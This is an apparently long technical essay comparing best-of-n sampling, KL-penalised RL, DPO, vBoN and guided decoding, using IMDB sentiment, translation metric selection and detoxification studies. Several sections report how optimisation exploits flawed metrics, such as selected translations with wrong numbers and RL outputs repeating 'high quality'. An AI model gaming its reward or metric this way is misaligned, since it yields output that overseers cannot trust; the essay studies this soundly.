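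A neural network also can't represent every distribution exactly, and this matters most when β is small. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of which pass. One model stays close to the base model's proportions among the passing outputs and passes 93% of the time. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. If these are the only options, the second scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064, although the exact tilt would have kept the variety.

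### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation

Best-of-n's KL divergence grows like ln n, while that of the unpenalised RL runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The quadratic growth would follow if each update shifted the score distribution by about the same amount in the same direction. The total shift would then be proportional to the number of steps, and shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats.

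So a run that reaches a divergence of 1 nat after 100 steps would reach 4 nats after 200 and 16 after 400. Best-of-n needs about 6 samples for 1 nat, 147 for 4 nats and 24 million for 16. In the paper's penalised runs, the divergence levelled off when the penalty was high enough. PPO also slows the growth, because it limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version.

Some of the divergence in an RL run may be unrelated to the score. Suppose training raises the pass rate from 20% to 97.2%, which adds 1.44 nats of divergence, and the model also drifts into starting every program with the same comment, which the base model wrote 5% of the time. If the comment is unrelated to passing, it adds another ln 20, or 3.0 nats, without raising the pass rate. The total of 4.4 nats would correspond to best-of-230 by the usual formula, but the pass rate is only that of best-of-16.

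This kind of useless drift is one reason why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* rejects KL as a common measure. Its penalised runs reached a higher proxy score than unpenalised ones at the same KL divergence, which fits the idea that a penalty discourages such drift. The proxy score is therefore a better measure for comparing how much best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning have optimised, though it doesn't show how each method reached that score.

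### Can we forecast where a run will end?

Unlike best-of-n's expected score, the result of an RL run depends on the random seed, the learning rate, the penalty and the length of training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. They therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a chosen value and lowering it when it was below. Each adjustment was at most 2%, so doubling β took at least 35 adjustments. Adjusting β in this way controls a run's final KL divergence but not its score.

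In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling on its pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. The lower ceiling came from a small mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the software that generates texts and those computed by the software that trains on them.

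Behaviour that the reward doesn't measure can vary even more. *Why2Speak* (2026) ran RL with three seeds for each of two reward objectives and measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. With accuracy as the reward, the three runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two objectives, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

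There is now good evidence that some RL runs are predictable, however. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the pass rate R on mathematics problems rises with training compute C. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for their recommended recipe, a run has 50% of its eventual gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times.

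| Run | Compute used for the fit (GPU-hours) | Compute forecast (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe variants, 8-billion-parameter model | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Longest run, 8-billion-parameter model | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 | 45,000 |

In each case the later results closely followed the forecast. Three repeats of the recommended recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, which suggests that the random seed need not matter much in a stable set-up. But Khatri and colleagues needed between a third and a half of each run to forecast the rest, and they usually discarded the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable. They also found that recipes have different ceilings, that some become unstable, and that a recipe that leads early can finish behind another. A forecast for one recipe therefore doesn't carry over to another,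 whereas a single pool of base-model samples can be used for every n.

The predicted quantity was the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues tried a harder test, using benchmarks from other fields. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and used them to forecast results up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were accurate for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

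They also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in log compute. Both fitted the first 200 steps with an average R² above 0.99 and were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the line did better for the model trained on mathematics alone, and the S-shape for the model trained on mathematics and code, so it wasn't possible to tell from the early data which curve would do better later. According to Cheng and colleagues' theory, this is because both curves are good local approximations to the same training dynamics.

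Two other papers forecast over a wider range. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results in two video-game environments at up to 100 times the training compute. Elo ratings, which depend on who beats whom, were much more predictable than average scores, perhaps for the same reason that win rates are easier to handle than raw scores in best-of-n. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a chess model's loss before RL predicted its performance after RL. Of these results, this comes closest to forecasting from the base model alone, but learning the relationship requires first running RL on several models.

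### Paying per answer or paying once

Best-of-n needs extra generations for every answer, while RL needs them only during training. Ziegler and colleagues used two million texts in training. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra texts per answer, so it would reach two million extra texts after about 133,000 answers. Best-of-64 generates 63 extra texts per answer and would reach that total after about 32,000 answers.

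These break-even points are too low because they count only generation. PPO also went through each batch four times to update the weights, and few people get the settings right on the first run. Five full trial runs would raise the break-even for best-of-16 to about 670,000 answers. The scale of training hasn't necessarily changed much. Cheng and colleagues used 1.6 million responses over 200 steps, though each response could be hundreds of times longer than Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations.

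RL therefore takes less compute overall when the metric is fixed and the model is heavily used, while best-of-n suits a small job or a metric that is likely to change. Switching from sentiment to toxicity requires another training run with RL, whereas best-of-n only needs a different classifier to score the samples.

### Distilling best-of-n into the weights

A compromise is to train a model to imitate best-of-n, so that one sample from the new model resembles the best of n samples from the old one. The simplest way is to fine-tune on the winning samples as ordinary training text, but Amini and colleagues found that this gave a poor balance between score and KL divergence.

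Their own method, variational best-of-n (vBoN), minimises the KL divergence from the model in training to the best-of-n distribution. A simplified version of the objective is

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ln u] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

Dividing this objective by n − 1 gives ordinary KL-penalised RL, with the log of the rank as the score and β = 1/(n − 1). By the earlier condition, its exact optimum is best-of-n when no texts tie or repeat. Amini and colleagues can therefore train with PPO, and n sets the strength of the penalty.

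Using the log of the rank also limits the reward for extreme texts. Moving from the 99th percentile of the base model's scores to the very top adds only 0.01 to ln u, however large the gap in raw scores. But a text that scores below every comparison sample has an estimated rank of zero, whose log is minus infinity, so an implementation needs a floor.

Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN instead trains the model on the best and worst of each set of n samples. Under the exact best-of-n distribution, the log of the multiplier n·uⁿ⁻¹ is higher for the best sample than for the worst by an average of (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 18.15 at n = 8. One term of the training loss pushes the model toward this gap, and a second raises the probability of the best samples. Training requires no new samples from the model.

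Distillation gives RL a target whose win rate and KL divergence are known before training starts, which RL normally lacks. If a model trained to imitate best-of-16 beats the base model 85% of the time instead of 94%, the training has fallen short, and this can be seen without fitting a curve. In Amini and colleagues' sentiment experiment, vBoN came closer to real best-of-n than the other fine-tuning methods did. But the trained network is still an approximation, with weights shared across prompts, and nothing enforces best-of-n's limit that no text becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model.

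## Positive-sentiment continuation of IMDB reviews as a test

Researchers often compare these methods on a small writing task. A language model gets the first few words of an IMDB film review and writes the rest, and a sentiment classifier scores the result. Because the task takes little compute and the score is a known function, researchers can score any number of outputs without human raters and estimate how well an ideal method would do.

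### Fiction scored by a review classifier

Ziegler and colleagues ran an earlier version of this test in 2019. Their prompts were excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and the model added 24 tokens to each. The base model was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had tuned on BookCorpus, and the score was the Amazon classifier's log odds. They called the task "mock sentiment" because a program replaced the human labelers and always picked the continuation with the highest score. RL on a reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices did nearly as well as RL on the classifier itself.

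They estimated the reward-KL frontier by reweighting base-model samples, giving each a weight proportional to exp(s/β), where s is its score and β is the size of the penalty. Suppose four samples have log odds of −2, 0, 1 and 3, an average of 0.5. At β = 1 their weights are 0.6%, 4.2%, 11.4% and 83.9%, and the weighted average score is 2.62. The KL divergence from the base model is the weighted average of ln(4w), where w is a sample's weight, and comes to 0.83 nats. Other values of β give the other points on the curve. (A real estimate needs far more than four samples, which can't represent a divergence above ln 4, or 1.39 nats.)

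PPO fell short of this curve after two million continuations mainly because training stopped early. Longer runs closed most of the gap. In any later plot of this kind, a PPO point below the frontier may therefore reflect the training budget more than the algorithm. Results also vary between random seeds, so a single run per penalty is weak evidence of where a method's curve lies.

The plot did not show how people would judge the results. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time in a comparison over 1,024 excerpts, each decided by a majority of three. A model could be exactly on the classifier's frontier and still lose such a comparison.

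### The task on film reviews

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) moved the test to IMDB reviews in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and later papers copied their five-step set-up.

1. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews from the IMDB training set. The result is the base model.
2. They took the first 2 to 8 tokens of reviews as prompts, 25,000 in all.
3. The base model wrote four continuations of each prompt.
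4. A large RoBERTa sentiment classifier scored the continuations. Four texts make six pairs, so this gave 150,000 comparisons, with the higher-scoring text always marked as the preferred one.
5. Each method trained a model, and the same RoBERTa classifier scored that model's continuations of test prompts.

They chose these fairly large models because the default ones wrote poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate scores.

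The method they were testing, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs directly. It needs no separate reward model and generates no new text during training. It starts from the rearranged formula for the exponential tilt, in which the score of a text x is β ln(P(x)/Q(x)) + β ln Z, with P as the trained model and Q as the base model. Z is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so subtracting the scores of two continuations removes it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between pairs, then says that a person prefers one text to another with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference in score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). DPO adjusts P to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

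$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{P(y_w)}{Q(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{P(y_l)}{Q(y_l)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred text and y_l the other one.

Say β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred review three times as likely as under the base model and the other review half as likely. The ratio of these changes is 6, so the gap is 0.1 × ln 6, or about 0.18, and the model assigns this choice a probability of only 54.5%. A probability of 90% would require a ratio of about 3.5 billion.

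Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO and PPO as optimising the same objective, which is right if choices are as noisy as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But choices in the sentiment task have no noise, so a review that scores 0.501 always beats one that scores 0.500. Once a model orders all the pairs correctly, widening the gaps always lowers the loss, so the loss has no finite minimum, and how far the model moves depends on when training stops as well as on β. DPO, like best-of-n, also depends only on how the classifier ranks the texts, whereas PPO on the classifier's own score depends on the values themselves.

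### DPO against PPO

To draw a method's frontier, one trains several models with different penalties, plots each model's average score against its KL divergence on test prompts, and traces the upper edge of the points. Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats and DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Including the other methods, they did 22 runs. They evaluated each run every 100 training steps, so each run contributes a series of points, including some from long before it converged.

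DPO had the highest average score at every divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO received the true classifier score in place of a learned reward model. This held both with off-the-shelf PPO settings and with normalised rewards, further tuning and larger batches.

That comparison is the informative one because a faulty reward model can't explain why PPO lost when it was trained on the true score. PPO optimizes the objective whose exact solution defines the frontier, so no method could have beaten it if its training had reached the optimum. The result therefore means that DPO got closer to the frontier with the training it had, which fits the gap that Ziegler and colleagues saw. The plot doesn't show how close DPO came, because it compares the methods only with one another.

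In 2024, papers on new variants of DPO routinely included the same plot. TDPO added a constraint at each token, ODPO required a wider gap in likelihood between two texts when their scores differed more, and DiscoPOP used a loss function that a language model had generated.

### Best-of-n and its imitators

The DPO sweep had no best-of-n runs on this task. Amini and colleagues added them when they tested vBoN, their method for training a model to imitate best-of-n. They used a smaller GPT-2 tuned on IMDB reviews as the base model and scored its continuations by the probability of "positive" from a DistilBERT classifier. They trained on 5,000 prompts and tested on 512. PPO, DPO, vBoN and BoNBoN (the method that trains on the best and worst of n samples) each had 32 or 33 runs across 11 or 16 settings. For vBoN and BoNBoN, n ranged from 1 to 512.

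Best-of-n led both of their plots, one of win rate against KL divergence and one of average score against KL divergence. The lead in win rate was certain before the experiment, because both coordinates of each best-of-n point came from the standard formulas, and Gui and colleagues had already shown that almost nothing can win more often at the same divergence. The lead in average score is a real finding. The exponential tilt is optimal for that measure and best-of-n generally isn't, so a fully trained PPO model should have matched or beaten best-of-n, but the trained models evidently fell short of that optimum.

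Amini and colleagues compared the trained models with one another by counting points on the Pareto front, which are the runs that no other run beats on both score and divergence.

| Method | Share of the front, win rate | Share of the front, average score |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so the fronts include only the trained models, not best-of-n. vBoN accounts for half of each front. DPO and PPO nearly swap shares between the two columns, and Amini and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trains on contrasts between texts.

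Two prompts show how that could happen. On one, nearly all of the base model's reviews score between 0.97 and 0.99. Moving from the middle of that range to the top raises the win rate from 50% to almost 100%, but adds only 0.01 to the average score. On the other, half the reviews score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Always writing a 0.9 review raises the win rate only to 75%, counting ties as half a win, but adds 0.4 to the average. DPO learns from which text is better, so it should do well on prompts like the first, where PPO gets almost no extra reward for improving.

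These shares are a rough measure. The smallest front that would produce the win-rate percentages has 24 points, with one each for PPO and BoNBoN, and the smallest front for average score has 30. Shares also don't show how far apart the methods are, and a method gains points on the front by having many runs in a sparsely covered part of the plot. The scores are also noisy. If each of the 512 test prompts gets one continuation, the standard error of an average score can be as large as 0.022, and picking the best of about 130 runs favours lucky ones.

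Still, the result qualifies the earlier finding by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO dominated PPO. If PPO accounts for a third of the front for average score, DPO can't have dominated it in this experiment. The two studies used different models, classifiers, numbers of prompts and PPO settings, and I can't tell from the plots which difference explains the different results.

Amini and colleagues also concede that DPO may have had a slight advantage, since it trained on six continuations of each prompt and most of the other methods trained on one. But vBoN also used a lot of base-model text, about 200 samples per prompt, or a million in total, to estimate ranks.

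### Steering on the same reviews

Two papers from 2025 used IMDB reviews to test guided decoding. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) steers a frozen model with a small network trained on preferences. The network estimates how likely a continuation from the current point is to be preferred to the one the base model would write by always choosing its most likely token. The decoder then favours tokens with high estimates. To reproduce the exponential tilt exactly, it would have to score each fragment by averaging exponentiated scores over all possible continuations, but the implementation approximates this with the average preference.

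Their version of the task is harder to steer. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, is given the first 60 tokens of a review and generates at most 60 more, and the classifier scores both parts together. The score is the DistilBERT classifier's raw "positive" output, which typically lies between −3 and 3. The table gives averages over 5,000 test prompts. Q# is a similar guided decoder that learns from the true scores, while Q#-HF learns from a reward model fitted to preferences.

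| Method | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.52 | – |
| Q# | 0.22 | 7.51 |
| PITA | 0.01 | 7.27 |
| Q#-HF | −0.44 | 5.22 |

PITA recovers most of the gain that Q# gets from the true scores, while Q#-HF gains almost nothing. One setting per method is too few to draw a frontier, but the σ√(2·KL) ceiling gives a rough check. At 7.27 nats, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations of the scores within a prompt, and PITA raised the score by 0.53. Unless the standard deviation within a prompt is only about 0.14, PITA is far below the ceiling. Best-of-n would need about 3,900 samples to reach the same KL. Half of the scored text is fixed in advance, which reduces the spread, so part of the shortfall may come from the task.

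Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, score complete drafts instead of fragments. For each likely next token, their method, SConE, drafts a rough continuation with a small auxiliary model and runs the sentiment classifier on it. SConE then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the average score of similar continuations, and reweights the token by that estimate. They tested it on the GPT-2 model tuned on IMDB, generating ten continuations for each of 600 prompts of 2 to 8 words, and evaluated the results with the same classifier they had used for steering.

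| Method | Average score (0–100) | Lowest of ten, averaged over prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.1 | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Beam search | 58.8 | 44.5 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-n | 60.7 | 15.2 | 10.8 |
| SConE | 93.1 | 84.5 | 21.0 |

Going from 57 to 93 without a rise in perplexity is a strong result for steering. The comparison with best-of-n is much less certain, because the best-of-n row looks wrong. If F(s) is the share of texts scoring at most s, best-of-2 gains ∫F(1 − F) ds over ordinary sampling. The drop from the average score to the average lowest score among ten texts is ∫(1 − F)(1 − (1 − F)⁹) ds, which is at most nine times as large. That drop is 44.3 points for ordinary sampling, so best-of-2 on the same samples has to gain at least 4.9, but the table shows best-of-n gaining only 3.6.

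So the best-of-n texts can't have come from the same distribution as the ordinary samples, and the halved perplexity also suggests different sampling settings. The paper also gives two different values for best-of-n's average lowest score, 70.79 in the discussion and 15.24 in the table. SConE leads best-of-n by 14 points using the first value and by 69 using the second.

The ordinary samples also show that this task requires little divergence. If 57% of the base model's reviews are positive, a method that drops the rest diverges from the base model by about 0.56 nats, or somewhat more when averaged over prompts with different shares. Three nats are enough to restrict a model to something it writes only 5% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues set divergence targets for PPO that ranged from 3 to 12 nats. Their base model was larger, but unless it wrote far fewer positive reviews, an ideal method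 would have come close to a perfect score before reaching the lowest target. Much of the plotted range therefore shows how much divergence a method wastes, and gives little information about how much an extra nat can improve the score.

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) starts from the idea that the base model already has the wanted behaviour. The method switches off one component of the network at a time, such as an attention head, and measures whether the preference for the wanted output rises or falls. On the same input, some components push toward that output and others push against it. A controller then adds a small learned change to the hidden states at a few of the places this search identified, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It learns from preference pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's.

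Zhang and colleagues mapped components on IMDB prompts in both GPT-2-large and Qwen2.5-14B, and compared the controller's performance with DPO's on GPT-2-large. Across sentiment, summarisation and factual question answering, controllers with 256 to 16,384 trained parameters performed competitively with DPO. The DPO models were released checkpoints, and they didn't match the training data or compute, so this isn't a controlled comparison of efficiency. But if training so few parameters can compete with retraining all of GPT-2-large, the sentiment task probably requires little more than amplifying something the model already does.

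### Why the plots can't share a graph

These papers all report sentiment, and most of them report a KL divergence, but the numbers mean different things.

| Paper | Base model | Score | Prompt | Distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 (124M), tuned on books | Amazon classifier, log odds | 32–64 tokens | KL over the 24-token continuation |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2-large, tuned on reviews | RoBERTa classifier | 2–8 tokens | KL summed over all tokens |
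| Amini and colleagues | GPT-2, tuned on reviews | DistilBERT, probability | 2–8 tokens | KL, by formula for best-of-n |
| Bobbili and colleagues | TinyLlama chat model | DistilBERT, raw "positive" output | 60 tokens | "Token-level" KL |
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-2, tuned on reviews | DistilBERT, probability | 2–8 words | None; perplexity instead |

The scale of the score alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose one method always writes reviews with log odds of 2, and another writes reviews with log odds of 3 nine times out of ten and −3 the rest of the time. The first method has the higher average probability (0.88 against 0.86), but the second has the higher average log odds (2.4 against 2.0). The raw output that Bobbili and colleagues report is a third scale. A classifier with two outputs computes its probability from the difference between them, so the "positive" output alone doesn't determine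 the probability that a review is positive.

The choice of classifier also matters. DistilBERT was trained on IMDB's own training reviews, so it should be accurate on ordinary film reviews. But it's a small model, and Rafailov and colleagues had switched to larger ones because they found the defaults somewhat inaccurate. Several later papers went back to small models, probably for convenience.

Prompt length affects how much a continuation's sentiment can be steered. After a prompt of a few words, the review could still turn out positive or negative. In the SConE experiment, unsteered continuations scored an average of 53 for prompts from negative reviews and 61 for prompts from positive ones. A 60-token prompt that is already a complaint leaves much less room for steering, especially if the classifier scores the prompt along with the continuation.

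Output length affects the horizontal axis because divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, a method reaches 1.2 nats after 24 tokens and 3 nats after 60, but a per-token average would put both at 0.05. The label "token-level" could mean either the sum or the average. PITA's figure of 7.27 nats is presumably the sum, since an average that high would come to more than 400 nats over a full continuation.

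Papers usually use a formula to calculate the divergence of best-of-n, but measure the divergence of other methods. The formula gives an upper bound, which can be far too high when scores are coarse. Classifier probabilities rarely tie exactly, so the formula is probably close here, but not all of the divergence is useful. For best-of-64, the formula gives 3.17 nats. With 57% of reviews positive, rounding the same scores to "positive" or "negative" and breaking ties at random would reduce the divergence to at most 0.56 nats. The average probability would hardly change if most positive reviews score near 1. The other 2.6 nats come from selecting the reviews that the classifier is most certain about, which aren't necessarily better.

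A fairer comparison would measure each method against the best possible curve for its own base model, classifier and prompts. Ziegler and colleagues could already do this in 2019, and it requires only base-model samples. Results could then be reported as, say, 80% of the attainable gain at 2 nats, which is much more comparable across set-ups than a raw score. The estimate becomes unreliable at high divergences, but the interesting part of the curve for this task is at low divergences.

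### When the classifier is also the judge

The more serious limit is that the classifier counts as the ground truth. If a method optimises the same score that defines success, the target can't fall while the proxy rises. The frontier then measures how efficiently the method optimises that score, but it can't show overoptimisation of the classifier.

PPO trained on a reward model fitted to the 150,000 comparisons is a partial exception. The fitted model is the proxy and the RoBERTa classifier is the target, so the plot could in principle show PPO exploiting errors in the fitted model, but it couldn't show any method exploiting errors in RoBERTa. PPO on the true score, best-of-n, vBoN and SConE all optimise RoBERTa's score directly, so the plot doesn't provide even this partial check for them.

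Bobbili and colleagues illustrate PITA's success with an example in which the continuation contradicts the prompt. The prompt is the opening of a review that complains about the writing, the direction and nearly all of the acting. PITA's continuation says that "the acting is excellent, with a lot of great performances". The text becomes more positive, as intended, but a sentiment classifier doesn't measure whether the review is consistent. KL divergence might rise a little because of the contradiction, but it would also rise with a sensible change of tone.

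A held-out scorer would catch some of these failures. The simplest is a second sentiment classifier, trained on different data, that scores the same outputs but is not used in the optimisation. Its scores mean little by themselves, because classifiers can disagree widely about the same output, as Lorandi and Belz found. The gap between the two classifiers' scores is more useful, measured as selection pressure increases. The gain is probably real sentiment if the gap is the same at n = 64 as at n = 1, but a wider gap means the method is finding texts that only the first classifier scores highly.

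Amini and colleagues did use a separate evaluator in their other experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, where they trained with a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and evaluated with a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n still scored best. But at high sampling temperatures, the average scores of DPO and BoNBoN fell near or below those of the untuned base model. Overoptimisation may not be the cause, since a high temperature can degrade text by itself. The two reward models also belong to the same family, so they may share errors that a more independent evaluator would expose.

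Human raters can judge things that no sentiment classifier measures, such as whether a review contradicts itself or still describes a particular film. Rafailov and colleagues collected human judgements for summaries but not for film reviews. Collecting them for reviews needn't be prohibitively expensive. With 1,024 comparisons, the number Ziegler and colleagues used, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 54% to 46% preference between two models would be distinguishable from chance. Researchers would need several training runs per method to tell whether the preference is due to the method or to chance variation between runs.

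## Which flaws in a metric each method finds

Every automatic metric overrates some texts. The base model writes some of these fairly often and would practically never write others. Best-of-n can return only overrated texts that appear among its n samples. Guided decoding can build a text that no reasonable number of samples would contain, because it shifts the odds a little at every token. A model trained with RL can learn that a pattern scores well and then produce it for every prompt.

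### Selection returns mistakes the base model already makes

Machine translation gives clear evidence about selection, because anyone who reads both languages can check the selected translation against its source. Quality-estimation (QE) decoding is best-of-n with a metric that scores each translation against its source. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that compares a translation with a reference. No reference is available during decoding, so the other samples serve as references for each sample, and the program keeps the one with the highest average score.

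*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used MBR to look for weaknesses in COMET, a neural metric trained to predict human ratings. Amrhein and Sennrich drew 100 translations of each sentence and read the one that MBR chose using COMET. One German sentence said that a musician called Green left a band in 1970, but the chosen translation gave the year as 1980. In another chosen translation, President Tebboune became "Tebboene". Most of the 100 samples usually had the right number or name, so a random sample would often have been more accurate than the chosen one.

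They then checked the numbers in all the winning translations, by program first and then by hand.

| Metric used to select | Numbers mistranslated |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ (overlap of characters and words) | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

COMET is sensitive to wrong numbers. In an earlier test, it mostly scored a correct human translation higher than the same translation with its numbers swapped. But real candidates differ in many ways at once. If a wrong year lowers the score by 0.02 and clumsy word order lowers it by 0.05, a smooth sentence with the wrong year scores higher than a clumsy one with the right year. Retraining the 2020 version on synthetic errors helped only partly, and the translations it selected still had less accurate numbers than those from beam search, a standard decoder that looks for the most probable translation.

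*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested selection with a much stronger translator, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and added human raters. It drew 128 translations per sentence and compared the selected ones with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. In the table, MetricX-QE and CometKiwi-23-XXL are QE metrics, XCOMET-XXL is a neural metric that uses a reference, and chrF measures character overlap with a reference. The automatic scores are averages over 14 language pairs, and the human scores are error points for Chinese to English. Lower is better for MetricX-QE and the human scores.

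| Decoding | MetricX-QE | CometKiwi | XCOMET-XXL | chrF | Human, news | Human, reviews | Human, manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.16 | 76.8 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 3.56 | 2.28 | 1.70 |
| Best of 128 by MetricX-QE | 0.35 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 3.90 | 2.71 | 2.98 |
| Best of 128 by CometKiwi | 0.94 | 85.5 | 86.6 | 51.7 | 4.16 | 2.62 | 2.21 |

Selecting with CometKiwi raised the CometKiwi score by 8.7 points, while selecting with MetricX-QE raised it by only 1.5. Some of that difference is expected, since any selector does best on its own scale. But the human raters found more errors after selection in all three kinds of text, even though scores improved on both QE metrics and XCOMET-XXL.

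For English to German, selecting with MetricX-QE reduced errors in speech transcripts from 3.59 to 2.60 but raised them in news from 1.95 to 3.28. Across six language pairs, selecting with a single metric didn't generally beat greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse.

One Chinese sentence says that a seller hasn't shipped an item but can do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". It reads well, but the rater gave it 10 penalty points for inaccuracy. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR can reward such errors partly because MetricX compares the samples only with one another, so an invented detail that appears in many samples can raise their scores.

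Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected this way. Kovacs and colleagues think those gains came mostly from better fluency and style, and that modern models have little room to improve there. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they had only one rater for each translation.

The bias is large enough to affect competitions. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that its automatic ranking, which a human evaluation will replace, may favour systems that rerank with metrics. How a system uses its metric also matters. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that round-robin voting between candidates agrees much better with human judgements than standard reranking.

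### Steering and filtering can make harmless text disappear

Detoxification aims to lower a metric, the toxicity score, instead of raising it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared steering with filtering on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The steering method, PPLM, nudges the model's hidden states. The filter drew up to four samples and returned the first one that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low, so it was close to best-of-4. A different classifier, Perspective API, scored the results. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

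| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 5% | 25% | 76% |
| Filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| PPLM and filter | 1% | 3% | 23% |
| PPLM, filter and filtered training data | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Much of this improvement was real. Average toxicity ratings from human annotators fell roughly in step with the classifier's scores. But after strong detoxification, annotators judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Many false alarms mentioned an identity group. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model trained on the most heavily filtered data.

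This pattern would arise even if no method had exploited the classifier. Suppose the classifier flags 120 of 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic and 20 are harmless. Detoxification removes 95 of the toxic ones and half of the harmless ones. Of the 15 flagged texts that remain, 10 are harmless, so the share of correct flags has dropped from 83% to 33% even though the classifier hasn't changed. When a method that lowers toxicity scores does exploit the classifier, the exploits are among the low-scoring texts, such as insults too indirect for the classifier to detect. The method can also lower scores by avoiding harmless text that the classifier scores as too toxic.

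Welbl and colleagues found evidence of that second problem in the models with filtered training data. Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors equally well. Afterwards it was worse at both, especially text about women. Its predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also tested a toxicity classifier that acts during decoding, and found that detoxification disproportionately damaged text in African-American English or with words such as "gay" and "Muslim". According to the paper, this happens because toxicity datasets often contain a spurious correlation between these features and the toxic label.

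Steering can turn a mild preference at each token into a large change to a whole text. If a classifier halves the probability of an identity word each time it could occur, a text with five such words becomes about 32 times rarer. Doubling the probability of 20 flattering words makes a text about a million times more likely, and best-of-n would need at least a million samples to match that. In PITA's film review, steering produced a good score from acceptable parts, but the review contradicted its prompt about the acting.

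Selection also reduces coverage. Best-of-4 makes a text at the 30th percentile about nine times rarer. If a biased classifier scores most texts about some group that low, most of those texts disappear.

The loss per token, the usual measure of a language model's quality, barely changes when this happens. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is now the length of the text in tokens. For a 100-token text and ε = 1%, the filter could make such texts up to 100 times rarer while raising the loss by at most 0.046 nats per token. Reading the output doesn't help much either, because the remaining texts look normal. Annotators found little difference in how grammatical, comprehensible or consistent the detoxified texts were.

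### Training repeats a pattern on every prompt

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". A text scored 1 if it got the label and 0 otherwise. When they used REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, with no penalty for moving away from the base model, typical outputs, all of which got the label, were "High quality performance high quality performance product" and "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality".

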